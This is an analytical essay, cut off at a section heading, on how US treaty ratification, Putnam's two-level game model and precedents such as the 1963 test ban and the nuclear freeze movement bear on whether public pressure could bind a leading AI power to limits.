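# Public opinion and treaty ratification as a route to binding limits on a leading AI power

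## How the United States takes on binding limits, and why a leader hesitates

Governments have at times agreed to limit dangerous technologies by capping the number of nuclear missiles, ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere and outlawing chemical weapons. In recent years, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked for comparable limits on artificial intelligence (AI), up to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A binding limit is one that a state has a legal duty to keep under a treaty or its own statutes, unlike a pledge or declaration.

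The leading AI power, the state ahead of its rivals in the technology, gives up the most under an equal limit. If two states agree not to build AI above a certain level of ability, the leader reaches the ceiling first and then waits while the other catches up. A freeze that kept both where they stood would preserve the leader's advantage but end its chance to extend it, while the follower would mostly be giving up systems it could not yet build. The leader may still want a limit if it fears the technology more than it fears the rival. Otherwise it has little to gain abroad from holding itself back, and other states have few means of making it do so. The pressure would then have to come mainly from its own voters and legislature. Could they make it accept a binding limit that its position abroad gives it reason to refuse?

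In December 2026, the question of binding limits on a leading AI power is mainly about the United States, which is slightly ahead of China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. This suggests a gap of about three months between the two countries, but the measure is rough. It leaves out closed Chinese models, and, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have had private models at these scores sooner.

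### The steps of a treaty, and where it can stop

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, but American lawyers use the word only for agreements that have the Senate's "advice and consent", which under the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present.

Only the president can open treaty negotiations, so a president who chooses not to can stop the process before it starts. The framers of the Constitution probably expected the Senate to advise during negotiations. George Washington went to the Senate chamber in August 1789 to consult about treaties with the Southern Indians, but observers reported that he left vowing never to do so in person again. Presidents soon began negotiating first and seeking the Senate's consent afterwards. The Supreme Court now treats negotiation as the president's power alone (Mulligan 2023, *International Law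 and Agreements*). Congress can request talks by resolution, and senators have observed some negotiations, but neither obliges the president to act.

The next step is signature, which in modern practice shows that the executive branch is content with the text. Signing does not make the United States a party, and the president has no duty to go further. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, cites a catalogue of more than 400 treaties that the United States signed and did not ratify between 1776 and 1976. Many lawyers hold that signing still obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not join. Bradley reads this duty narrowly, as a ban only on conduct that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. On that reading,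 a signatory keeps most of its freedom while it decides whether to ratify.

A president may hold a signed treaty for a long time, since there is no deadline for sending it to the Senate. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and never submitted it, apparently because it expected opposition in the Senate. Barack Obama's administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty, on international sales of conventional weapons, in September 2013 but did not send it to the Senate until December 2016. By then the administration had about six weeks left and the treaty had no chance, as Bromund (2017) noted with approval in *A Simple Plan in 2017 for the Arms Trade Treaty*. Donald Trump later asked the Senate to return the treaty and disowned the signature. *President Trump "Unsigns" Arms Trade Treaty*, part of a survey of legal practice edited by Jean Galbraith,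 covers the episode. A new president can also abandon a predecessor's treaty without formally withdrawing the signature. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a limit on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, in 1979. Three years later Ronald Reagan's secretary of state told senators that the administration considered it dead.

A treaty that reaches the Senate goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, whatever its subject. The committee can recommend the treaty, oppose it, pass it on without a recommendation or do nothing. Doing nothing is a very effective way to stop a treaty, because treaties do not lapse as bills do when a two-year Congress ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that an unreported treaty stays with the committee, while one that the committee has reported but the Senate has not finished with returns to the committee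 to be reported again. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1989. *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a study published by the U.S. Senate in 2001, says the committee usually takes up a treaty after a year or two. Even that delay is several times the American lead in Raschka's figures, so the balance between the two countries could change considerably between the signing of an AI treaty and the Senate's vote, and the treaty's terms might no longer suit it.

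The treaty moves from the committee to the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the full Senate, and the majority leader decides whether and when to call it up. Opponents can prolong the debate, and ending it over their objections takes 60 votes. Senators may amend the treaty's text, but far more often they attach conditions to the resolution of ratification, the document on which they finally vote. A reservation changes what the United States must do without changing the text. For example, when the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where this would keep civilian casualties down (Congressional Research Service, *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties*, 2022). An understanding clarifies a vague term, a declaration gives the Senate's opinion, and other conditions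 may require the president to certify a fact or send reports.

Each of these conditions needs only a simple majority, while the final vote needs two-thirds of the senators present. That is 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 senators can stop a treaty that the other 66 want. Opponents who cannot find 34 votes can still defeat a treaty by helping to build a majority for a condition that the foreign partner will not accept. This seems to be uncommon. According to the U.S. Senate study, senators usually vote down reservations that would really alter the obligations, and they have approved the vast majority of treaties without conditions. Outright rejection is also rare, though mostly because a treaty without enough support seldom gets a vote.

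Under American law, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents to it, and can still decline to do so because of the Senate's conditions or for any other reason. If senators have changed the text, the president must reopen negotiations. Tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil from the 1960s never took effect because the Senate had added reservations that the president or the partner would not accept. If no such obstacle arises, the governments exchange or deposit their instruments of ratification and the treaty enters into force.

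Even then, the treaty may change little inside the country. American courts can apply some treaty provisions directly as federal law, but others need a statute first. Lower courts have held that provisions that spend money or create crimes need one, because those powers belong to Congress. A limit on private companies backed by criminal penalties would therefore need a statute, and the House of Representatives, which has no vote at any earlier step, would have to agree to it. Whether the House may refuse has been disputed since at least 1796, when Alexander Hamilton held that it had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain and James Madison held that it could decide for itself. Mulligan finds no judicial opinion that settles the matter. If Congress refuses, the United States is still bound to its treaty partners and may be in default.

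A later president can also take the country out of a treaty. The Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties, and during the twentieth century presidents came to do it without asking Congress. Some members of Congress sued President Carter in 1978 to keep a defence treaty with Taiwan in force, but failed.

### Other ways to make a commitment

By the estimates that Mulligan cites, more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, is one that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation, before or after the president concludes it. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam war. Presidents also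 make executive agreements under the authority of a treaty that the Senate has already approved.

Congress can also restrict the country's own conduct by statute, without a foreign partner. A president can make a non-binding pledge, which may carry political weight but does not change the law. Neither is an international agreement in the legal sense.

| Form | Approval needed at home | Legal duty to other states? | Who can end it |
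|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Yes | The president, in modern practice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and the president | Yes | The president, unless the statute restricts this (disputed) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president |
| Statute | Majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | No | Congress, by a new statute |
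| Non-binding pledge | The president | No | The president |

A president cannot always choose the easiest form of agreement. No court has said which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, so custom and politics mostly decide, and arms control agreements are customarily treaties. When it consented to several arms treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider any "militarily significant" cut in American forces or armaments only as a treaty. A 1961 statute, as amended, is less strict. It generally bars the executive from accepting such limits except by treaty or with further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve the first American-Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear missiles as a congressional-executive agreement, a five-year stopgap while the two sides negotiated a permanent one.

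What Washington and Beijing have announced on AI so far looks much more like the bottom row. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers a September understanding between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the channel was to be a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" meeting by November. (The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not imply talks about superintelligence in the usual sense.) AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent was describing an understanding between leaders, with no treaty for senators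 to vote on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Kyoto Protocol Failed and How U.S. Presidents Make Treaties Today* discusses the trade-off in skipping Congress, which makes commitments easier for a president to make but also easier for the next one to abandon.

### Who can press, and at which step

Voters have no direct say on a treaty. They choose a president every four years and about a third of the Senate every two, so roughly two-thirds of senators are at least two years away from their next election. Members of the House face voters every two years, which makes them more sensitive to public pressure. But they vote on a limit only if it is a statute or a congressional-executive agreement, or if a treaty needs an implementing law.

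A mass movement probably has the most influence at the start, when the aim is to get a president to open negotiations or Congress to pass a resolution asking for them. Later the work becomes more specialised. The Committee on Foreign Relations customarily leaves a treaty pending long enough for the public to comment, and organised groups are the most likely to use that time. Parties matter most through the committee's chair and the majority leader, who control whether the treaty advances. The armed forces have influence early, through advice that shapes the American negotiating position, and again when officers testify to senators about whether the country would be safe under the limit. Companies can lobby at every stage, and an obvious target for them is the implementing law, where Congress writes the definitions and penalties.

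Presidents feel this pressure even over treaties they do not want to join. In 2002 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, asked George W. Bush's administration to make clear that it would never ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The administration repeated that the protocol was fatally flawed, but it never sent the United Nations a formal notice like the one it had just sent about the International Criminal Court. Bradley cites this as an example of an administration speaking to two audiences. By staying ambiguous at home, an administration avoids a fight with the treaty's supporters and with opponents of other treaties, who might demand that it formally reject those too.

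Opponents can stop a treaty at any step of the procedure, so its supporters have to succeed at every one, often across more than one presidency. People who have considered whether domestic pressure could still bind a leading power tend to give one of three answers. Some hold that a sufficiently frightened and organised public can make refusing a limit more politically damaging to a government than accepting one. Others expect the attempt to fail at ratification, because a minority of senators can block what most of the public wants. And some doubt that the public is an independent force, because people largely take their views on unfamiliar questions from politicians they trust. Those politicians would then decide whether opinion favours a limit or a race.

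## Two-level games: how approval at home shapes what can be agreed abroad

All three answers assume something about how a country's domestic politics affects its bargaining abroad. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described that bargaining as a game a leader plays at two tables at once, one at home and one abroad. He began with the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan pledged to seek faster growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy it seemed to be conceding to foreigners, but that faction had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, for example, posed as reluctant while privately favouring the stimulus. Putnam concluded that the leaders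 would probably not have changed course without foreign pressure, and that foreign pressure would have failed without those allies inside each government.

### Two tables and one agreement

A leader faces foreign counterparts at the international table, and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at the domestic one. Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's own side decides whether to accept it. He calls any such decision "ratification", a much wider use of the word than in American law. It covers the Senate's vote, but also trade unions' decision to go along with an austerity programme or wreck it. The people who decide need not be voters or their representatives. Japan's armed forces, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The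 model can therefore in principle cover a rival without competitive elections, such as China.

In practice the two stages overlap. Negotiators sound out their own side before they begin, and if they expect a rejection they may drop the talks without any vote. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. The number of treaties the Senate has voted down is therefore a poor measure of how many agreements it has prevented.

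The model's central idea is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would win approval at Level II in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both countries must accept the same text, so legislators must choose between that text and no agreement, even if they would have preferred different terms.

An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap, and large win-sets are more likely to overlap than small ones. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, which were then rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons. In Putnam's reading, war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

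Research on cooperation between states had mostly focused on voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating. Putnam added involuntary defection, in which a leader would keep the promise but cannot get it approved at home. In trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing some imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to go along. A foreign government therefore has to judge both whether an American president is honest and whether the president can get an agreement approved. Even afterwards, it may struggle to tell which was the problem, since a president who has had second thoughts can blame the Senate. Chinese negotiators considering an AI treaty would have reason to ask whether the president could get it ratified, since the United States signed SALT II and never ratified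 it.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on three things: what people at home want and the coalitions they form, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiator's tactics.

Robert Putnam's basic rule is that the less people lose if there is no agreement, the smaller the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. He expected this to matter especially for self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most citizens lose little if talks fail. He predicted that such countries would make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in the ones they do make.

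The same reasoning applies to a leading power, which keeps its advantage if talks fail. A senator who thinks only about the rivalry should therefore accept a mild limit at most, while one who fears the technology itself would see the lack of an agreement as harmful. In the model's terms, a movement for limits is trying to raise what people believe they would lose without an agreement. Alarm about the rival will usually work against the movement by making a limit look like a concession. But it could conceivably help if people came to think their country might lose the race.

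What can be agreed abroad also depends on whether people at home disagree about what they want or only about how much to risk for it. Putnam puts arms control and the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s in the second category. Hardly anyone in Washington complained that a treaty would cut Soviet weapons too much. The argument was between hawks, who preferred no treaty to a poor one, and doves, who feared having no treaty. This kind of division makes agreement harder because the hawks may block it.

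A country whose people want opposite things can be easier to bargain with than a united one. In Putnam's example, 45% of a country would accept only agreement A, another 45% would accept only agreement B, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each agreement could win 55%, so a foreign partner could get whichever it preferred. If 90% would accept only A, B could not pass. But this works only under majority rule. With a two-thirds requirement like the Senate's, neither agreement would pass in the divided country.

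The active part of the public matters more than the public as a whole. People with a concentrated stake are the most likely to take part, and for an AI limit these would include the companies it restricts. Putnam also warns that politicising an issue often draws in groups who worry less about the talks failing, which shrinks the win-set. This seems to have happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks. A mass movement to force restraint on AI would politicise the issue, and so might make a treaty harder to agree. Woodrow Wilson took the opposite view in 1919, when he toured the country to rouse support for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed to get it ratified.

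The size of the win-set depends partly on domestic institutions. Requiring a two-thirds vote for ratification almost always produces a smaller win-set than requiring a simple majority. Jimmy Carter, who needed 67 Senate votes for the Panama Canal treaty, called the power of 34 senators to block a treaty an "unhappy and unique feature of our democracy". Strong discipline in the governing party enlarges the win-set, because the leader can count on its members to support a wider range of agreements.

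Tactics come last because they work within limits set mostly by preferences and institutions. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements, to win their votes on the Panama Canal treaties. Such side payments are useful to the extent that they raise the chance of approval, so a small favour to an undecided senator can do more than a large one to a senator who was already going to vote yes. Foreign negotiators can help by aiming their concessions at the people whose votes are in doubt. All of this is easier for a popular leader, so foreign governments have a reason to care about a president's standing at home.

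A leader can also make the win-set smaller, sometimes by accident. Putnam notes that negotiators rally their own supporters to look firm abroad, for instance by talking about a "missile gap", and that the effect on opinion may be irreversible. A president who spends two years telling voters that the country must beat China in AI, partly to gain leverage in talks, may be unable to persuade them to accept a compromise.

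### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Limits on AI training are placed on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a full halt), and any agreed limit applies equally to the leading power and its rival. The president would accept anything from 0 to 40. The pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority when senators are ranked from most to least favourable, would accept 0 to 25. The rival would accept 20 to 60, because it thinks a limit below 20 would be too weak to stop the leader from pulling further ahead and one above 60 would sacrifice too much of its own programme.

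A deal has to suit all three, so it must lie between 20 and 25. The president would accept up to 40, but that makes no difference because the senator won't accept more than 25.

The table shows how the range changes. The last column compares the terms by assuming that the two governments settle in the middle of the range open to them, though real negotiators may well not.

| Situation | President accepts | Pivotal senator accepts | Rival accepts | Possible deals | Midpoint |
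|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 to 40 | 0 to 25 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 25 | 22.5 |
| A movement for limits shifts the senator | 0 to 40 | 0 to 35 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 35 | 27.5 |
| Alarm about the rival shifts the senator | 0 to 40 | 0 to 15 | 20 to 60 | None | None |
| The president can act without the Senate | 0 to 40 | No vote | 20 to 60 | 20 to 40 | 30 |

When the movement shifts the senator from 25 to 35, the range of possible deals grows from 5 points to 15, and the limit is likely to be stricter. When alarm about the rival instead shifts the senator from 25 to 15, no deal is possible, even though the president and the rival want the same things as before and as many as 66 senators might still vote for a deal at 20. A side payment could make a deal possible again, but it would have to move the senator back to at least 20.

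The movement gains nothing by pushing the senator beyond 40, because the president then becomes the obstacle. Putnam gives the chief negotiator a veto, since a leader who dislikes an agreement can decline to make it even if it would pass at home. He allows an exception when everyone knows that refusing an agreement that would pass at home would endanger the leader's hold on office. The foreign government then has considerable leverage. A movement therefore has some hope of swaying a reluctant president, though less if the president cannot run again and worries mainly about the party's prospects.

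Pressure can also reach senators who were not blocking a deal. If campaigners persuade thirty senators who would already have accepted 40 to accept 80, the possible deals still range from 20 to 25. A national poll could show a large rise in support for strict limits without any change in the pivotal senator's position.

Doubts about the Senate can prevent an agreement even if no senator changes position. Putnam argues that a government unsure of its partner's ability to deliver will value the agreement less and ask for more in return. Suppose the rival therefore insists on at least 26 instead of 20. The pivotal senator will still accept no more than 25, so no deal is possible.

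The example is too simple in at least one way that matters for AI. It assumes that a senator who accepts a limit of 25 would also accept a looser one, but some supporters of strict limits might prefer no treaty to one they thought would give only the appearance of safety. If the 67 votes had to include some senators who would reject any limit below 30 and others who would reject any limit above 25, no limit would pass, and there would be no single pivotal senator to persuade.

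### Whether tied hands help a negotiator

A small win-set can be an advantage as well as a handicap. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions, an idea later researchers named the Schelling conjecture. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept a proposal may get a better one. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty needed the votes of 67 senators, and Carter wrote to their leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would put ratification at serious risk.

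In the invented example, suppose the president would accept a limit as strict as 40 but prefers a looser one. Acting alone, the president would settle at 30. If a pivotal senator will accept nothing stricter than 25, the settlement is 22.5. The president gains 7.5 points by having less freedom, though campaigners for strict limits would see that change as a loss.

Research on trade gives the conjecture some support. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the European Union's frequent success in bargaining with the United States to the power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. A European negotiator who needs the approval of many governments has a believable reason to refuse. But the study concerns trade talks between allies, who expect to keep dealing with each other and for whom a failed round is seldom a disaster. Failed talks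 between rivals over an AI treaty may have worse consequences.

The third row of the table shows where the advantage ends. A senator at 25 improves the president's terms, but a senator at 15 leaves the president with no terms at all. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, reached a similar result in a formal model of trade agreements, in which a hawkish legislature is one that wants more protection against imports. Pointing to the legislature wins concessions from the foreign country only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

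They then added an election, so the executive has to guess what the legislature will want when it votes on the agreement. With that change, a wider division between executive and legislature makes a failed ratification more likely and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country, the reverse of what Schelling's argument predicts. The assumption fits American treaties rather well, because they usually wait in committee and the senators who vote on a treaty may not be the ones the president consulted at the start.

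*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) presents a formal version of Putnam's model that separates uncertainty about the foreign government from uncertainty about one's own side. If negotiators know what their own side will accept, domestic constraints may improve their bargaining position but do not make ratification difficult, even when the two governments are unsure about each other. Ratification can fail when negotiators are unsure what their own side will accept. Even then, a constrained negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained one, because the better terms can outweigh the risk of failure.

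Suppose the pivotal senator's limit in the invented example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 15 and 35, instead of being exactly 25. The average is the same, but a deal at 25 would fail half the time. A deal at 20, the loosest the rival would accept, would still fail one time in four. The president would learn the actual limit only from the vote.

In a later paper, *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, Iida (1996) found that the obvious remedy, asking senators beforehand, can make things worse. If people at home know that a negotiator is polling them before the talks, or that rejecting an agreement will lead to new talks, they have a reason to vote strategically. A senator who would accept 25 may hold out at 18, hoping that the president will come back with something better. This tightens the constraint on the president even though nobody's real preferences have changed.

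Elections may also affect whether a negotiator wants a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models leaders who bargain abroad while voters judge them on what they are likely to do next. Hawks seem to have an advantage in international bargaining because they can hold out for more, but in the model this advantage can lead them to reject agreements that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse terms than a dove would. A plausible reason for the rejections is that voters value a tough bargainer most while the issue is unsettled, so a hawk may not want to settle it before an election.

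Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states tend to avoid tying their hands. The argument is about threats to go to war, where being unable to back down is plainly dangerous, so it applies only loosely to treaties. In any case, American presidents do not choose the Senate's two-thirds rule. They can exploit it when it helps, but they cannot relax it if the pivotal senator turns out to be more hostile than they told the other side.

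### Links that run around the leader

In the basic model, the two negotiators are the only formal link between their countries' domestic politics. Putnam admits that leaving out alliances between groups in different countries is "a considerable simplification", and says it misleads most when an issue attracts little public attention or the governments negotiate often. Knopf (1993) treats this omission as a serious fault in *Beyond two-level games*.

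Knopf distinguishes three kinds of link that the two-level model does not separate. Transgovernmental links connect officials in one government with a faction in another. Transnational links connect private groups across borders, such as peace movements in two countries. Cross-level links connect people in one country directly with the government of another, as when protesters in West Germany influence a debate inside the American administration. He also adds a third level for allies, whose interests can shape a negotiation they are not part of.

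Knopf's test case is the American-Soviet talks of the 1980s on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the missiles that could reach targets across Europe. The United States opened with the "zero option", an offer to cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Knopf argues that allied officials and European protesters together pushed Washington into making this offer. The protests worked partly through European governments, which feared their own voters, and partly by strengthening one side of the argument among American officials. He interviewed 23 officials from several agencies for a wider study of American arms control policy, and 17 of them raised these talks or European pressure without being asked. This is good evidence that the pressure was on officials' minds, but weaker evidence of how much it changed, since the interviews he dates took place in 1989,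 well after the offer, and European protest was only one of the things officials were weighing.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven studies that apply the two-level approach to subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. One theme is that a bargain can fail when negotiators ignore people at home. Knopf makes a related complaint, that this research concentrates almost entirely on how chief negotiators manipulate domestic and international bargaining, and treats groups at home mainly as obstacles or as votes to win. In his account of the missile talks, these groups help to set the agenda. He also suggests that some kinds of cross-border link tend to produce large changes in a government's position, where ordinary bargaining might produce small ones.

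This is a substantial gap for an AI limit. A movement might matter most before there is any agreement to approve, by getting a particular proposal onto the negotiating agenda. It might also work through an allied government, or find officials in Washington who already want a limit but are losing the argument, as the German advocates of a stimulus were in 1978. Foreign links can also hurt a movement, because opponents can more easily dismiss one that appears to be helping the rival. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote that Soviet manipulation of Western opinion had been a major American concern in the missile talks.

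### What the model can predict

Despite these gaps, the model gives some usable predictions. Pressure at home should matter most when it reaches whoever currently sets the limit on a deal, whether the pivotal senator or the president. It should affect the terms of an agreement as well as the chance of getting one. If the range of possible deals is already narrow, as one would expect for a leading power, a modest change in the Senate could make an agreement possible or prevent one.

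The model takes people's preferences as given, so it can't predict the direction of the pressure. Putnam says that any testable version of the model needs a theory of domestic politics, but he leaves open which one, mentioning Marxist, interest-group and bureaucratic theories as candidates. Fear of AI might move the pivotal senator to 35, while fear of China might move the same senator to 15, and both fears could be widespread in the same electorate. The model can predict what would follow in each case, but not which fear would prevail or whether it would influence the Senate.

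## The case that public pressure can move a leading power: the test ban and the nuclear freeze

The best-documented attempts by a frightened public to restrain a leading power concern nuclear weapons. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that modern nuclear arms control came mainly from a worldwide citizens' campaign, which he calls the biggest mass movement in modern history. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf is more cautious. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he concludes from his earlier research that protest can get governments to negotiate, and sometimes determines what they negotiate about, but has little influence on the terms once serious bargaining begins. Both men sympathised with the movement they studied, and Knopf had worked for it as a student. Much of the evidence comes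 from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which never got the agreement it asked for.

### The test ban of 1963

In the 1950s, open-air American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban, but as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which Washington was certain to refuse. President Dwight Eisenhower endorsed the idea of a ban in 1957. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, attribute this partly to his worries about a costly arms race and partly to growing public concern, in the United States and abroad, about the health effects of testing. Knopf gives the public more of the credit. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for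 Peace". In Knopf's account, American and foreign protest convinced the administration that any talks would have to put testing first.

In August 1958, a few months after the Soviet government promised to stop testing if others did, Eisenhower offered talks and a one-year suspension of American tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went nearly three years without a full-scale test. But they could not agree on inspections, which the Americans wanted in order to guard against cheating and the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere in September 1961. President John F. Kennedy, under pressure from legislators and the military, resumed underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, at least five years after public alarm began to influence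 American policy.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reduce tension and calm public fears. The following July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. Negotiators in Moscow took ten days to finish the treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, so the treaty was a binding limit on a leading power.

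Kennedy thought that the Senate would approve the treaty only if the public strongly supported it. He made his case on television the day after the talks ended, promising less fallout, less international tension and a better chance of stopping other countries from getting the bomb. He also needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, because senators would ask them whether the country would be safe. Kennedy promised the chiefs an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, and they gave the treaty a grudging endorsement. These were large side payments, in Putnam's sense, because they committed the government to continue much of the activity that the movement wanted to end.

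The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September 1963, seven weeks after the signing, by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, supported the treaty and most Republican senators voted for it, according to Council for Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009). The day before the vote, Senator John Tower tried to delay the treaty until the parties added on-site inspections, which Khrushchev had already refused. Tower's proposal failed by 16 votes to 76, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*.

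Historians could read that margin as a sign that Kennedy's campaign worked or that he hardly needed it. Time's *Foreign Relations*, written just after the vote, said the outcome had never been in serious doubt, but the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits Kennedy with winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate". Both could be right if the campaign had settled the matter before the debate began. Either way, by the summer of 1963 the public was no longer pushing a reluctant president. Kennedy was rousing the public to move the Senate, which fits Knopf's finding that citizens' groups can regain influence at ratification if they have an ally in the White House.

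The treaty achieved its main aim of reducing fallout. It did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for about three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that by removing the most visible and hated part of the arms race, the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Public alarm about AI could have a similar result if it produced a limit on the harms people can see but left companies free to build more capable systems.

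### A proposal for both superpowers

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of anti-nuclear activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many of the activists wanted the United States to stop on its own. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

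The freeze proposal assumed that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would lose by stopping. Forsberg also argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than the complicated ceilings in earlier agreements. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) were less confident. Satellites and similar means could track missile deployment and tests of whole systems, but would have much more trouble tracking production and component tests. A freeze would therefore need far more monitoring than the earlier agreements.

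Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, writes that the organisers planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then what they called Middle America, and only after that to take the freeze into elections. They put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the traditional peace organisations of the East Coast. Activists in western Massachusetts did not wait. They got the freeze onto local ballots in November 1980, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried when he won the presidency the same day.

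Reagan's policies and remarks then drew many people to the movement. He began the largest peacetime increase in defence spending in American history, and in October 1981 he suggested that a nuclear exchange might stay confined to Europe. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, then the largest political rally the country had seen. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed a freeze, as had one or both houses of 23 state legislatures.

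The 1982 freeze referendums came closer to a national vote on arms policy than anything before them. Wisconsin approved the freeze in September. In November, eight of the nine other states voting on it also approved it, and Arizona rejected it. Santese's *The SDI* (2023) reports the campaign's own count as about 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against, or roughly 60% support. Support varied by state. It was 66% in New Jersey, 62% in Oregon and 59% in Rhode Island, according to Ballotpedia's pages on *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, Oregon Measure 5 and Rhode Island's Proposal 10. In California, Reagan's home state, the measure got 52.3% after he campaigned against it (UC Law San Francisco, 1982).

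None of these votes bound the federal government. California's measure only required the governor to write to the president and other officials. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate. At least some supporters of the freeze must have voted for him anyway.

Polls from the period show the same wide support and leave similar doubts about its depth. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in six polls the year before. But in a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the freeze campaign. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, cites another poll, from April 1982, in which 74% wanted a freeze by both countries but 56% had formed no opinion of Reagan's own disarmament policies. The White House could therefore still try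 to persuade many people that the president had a better plan.

### Congress and the 1984 election

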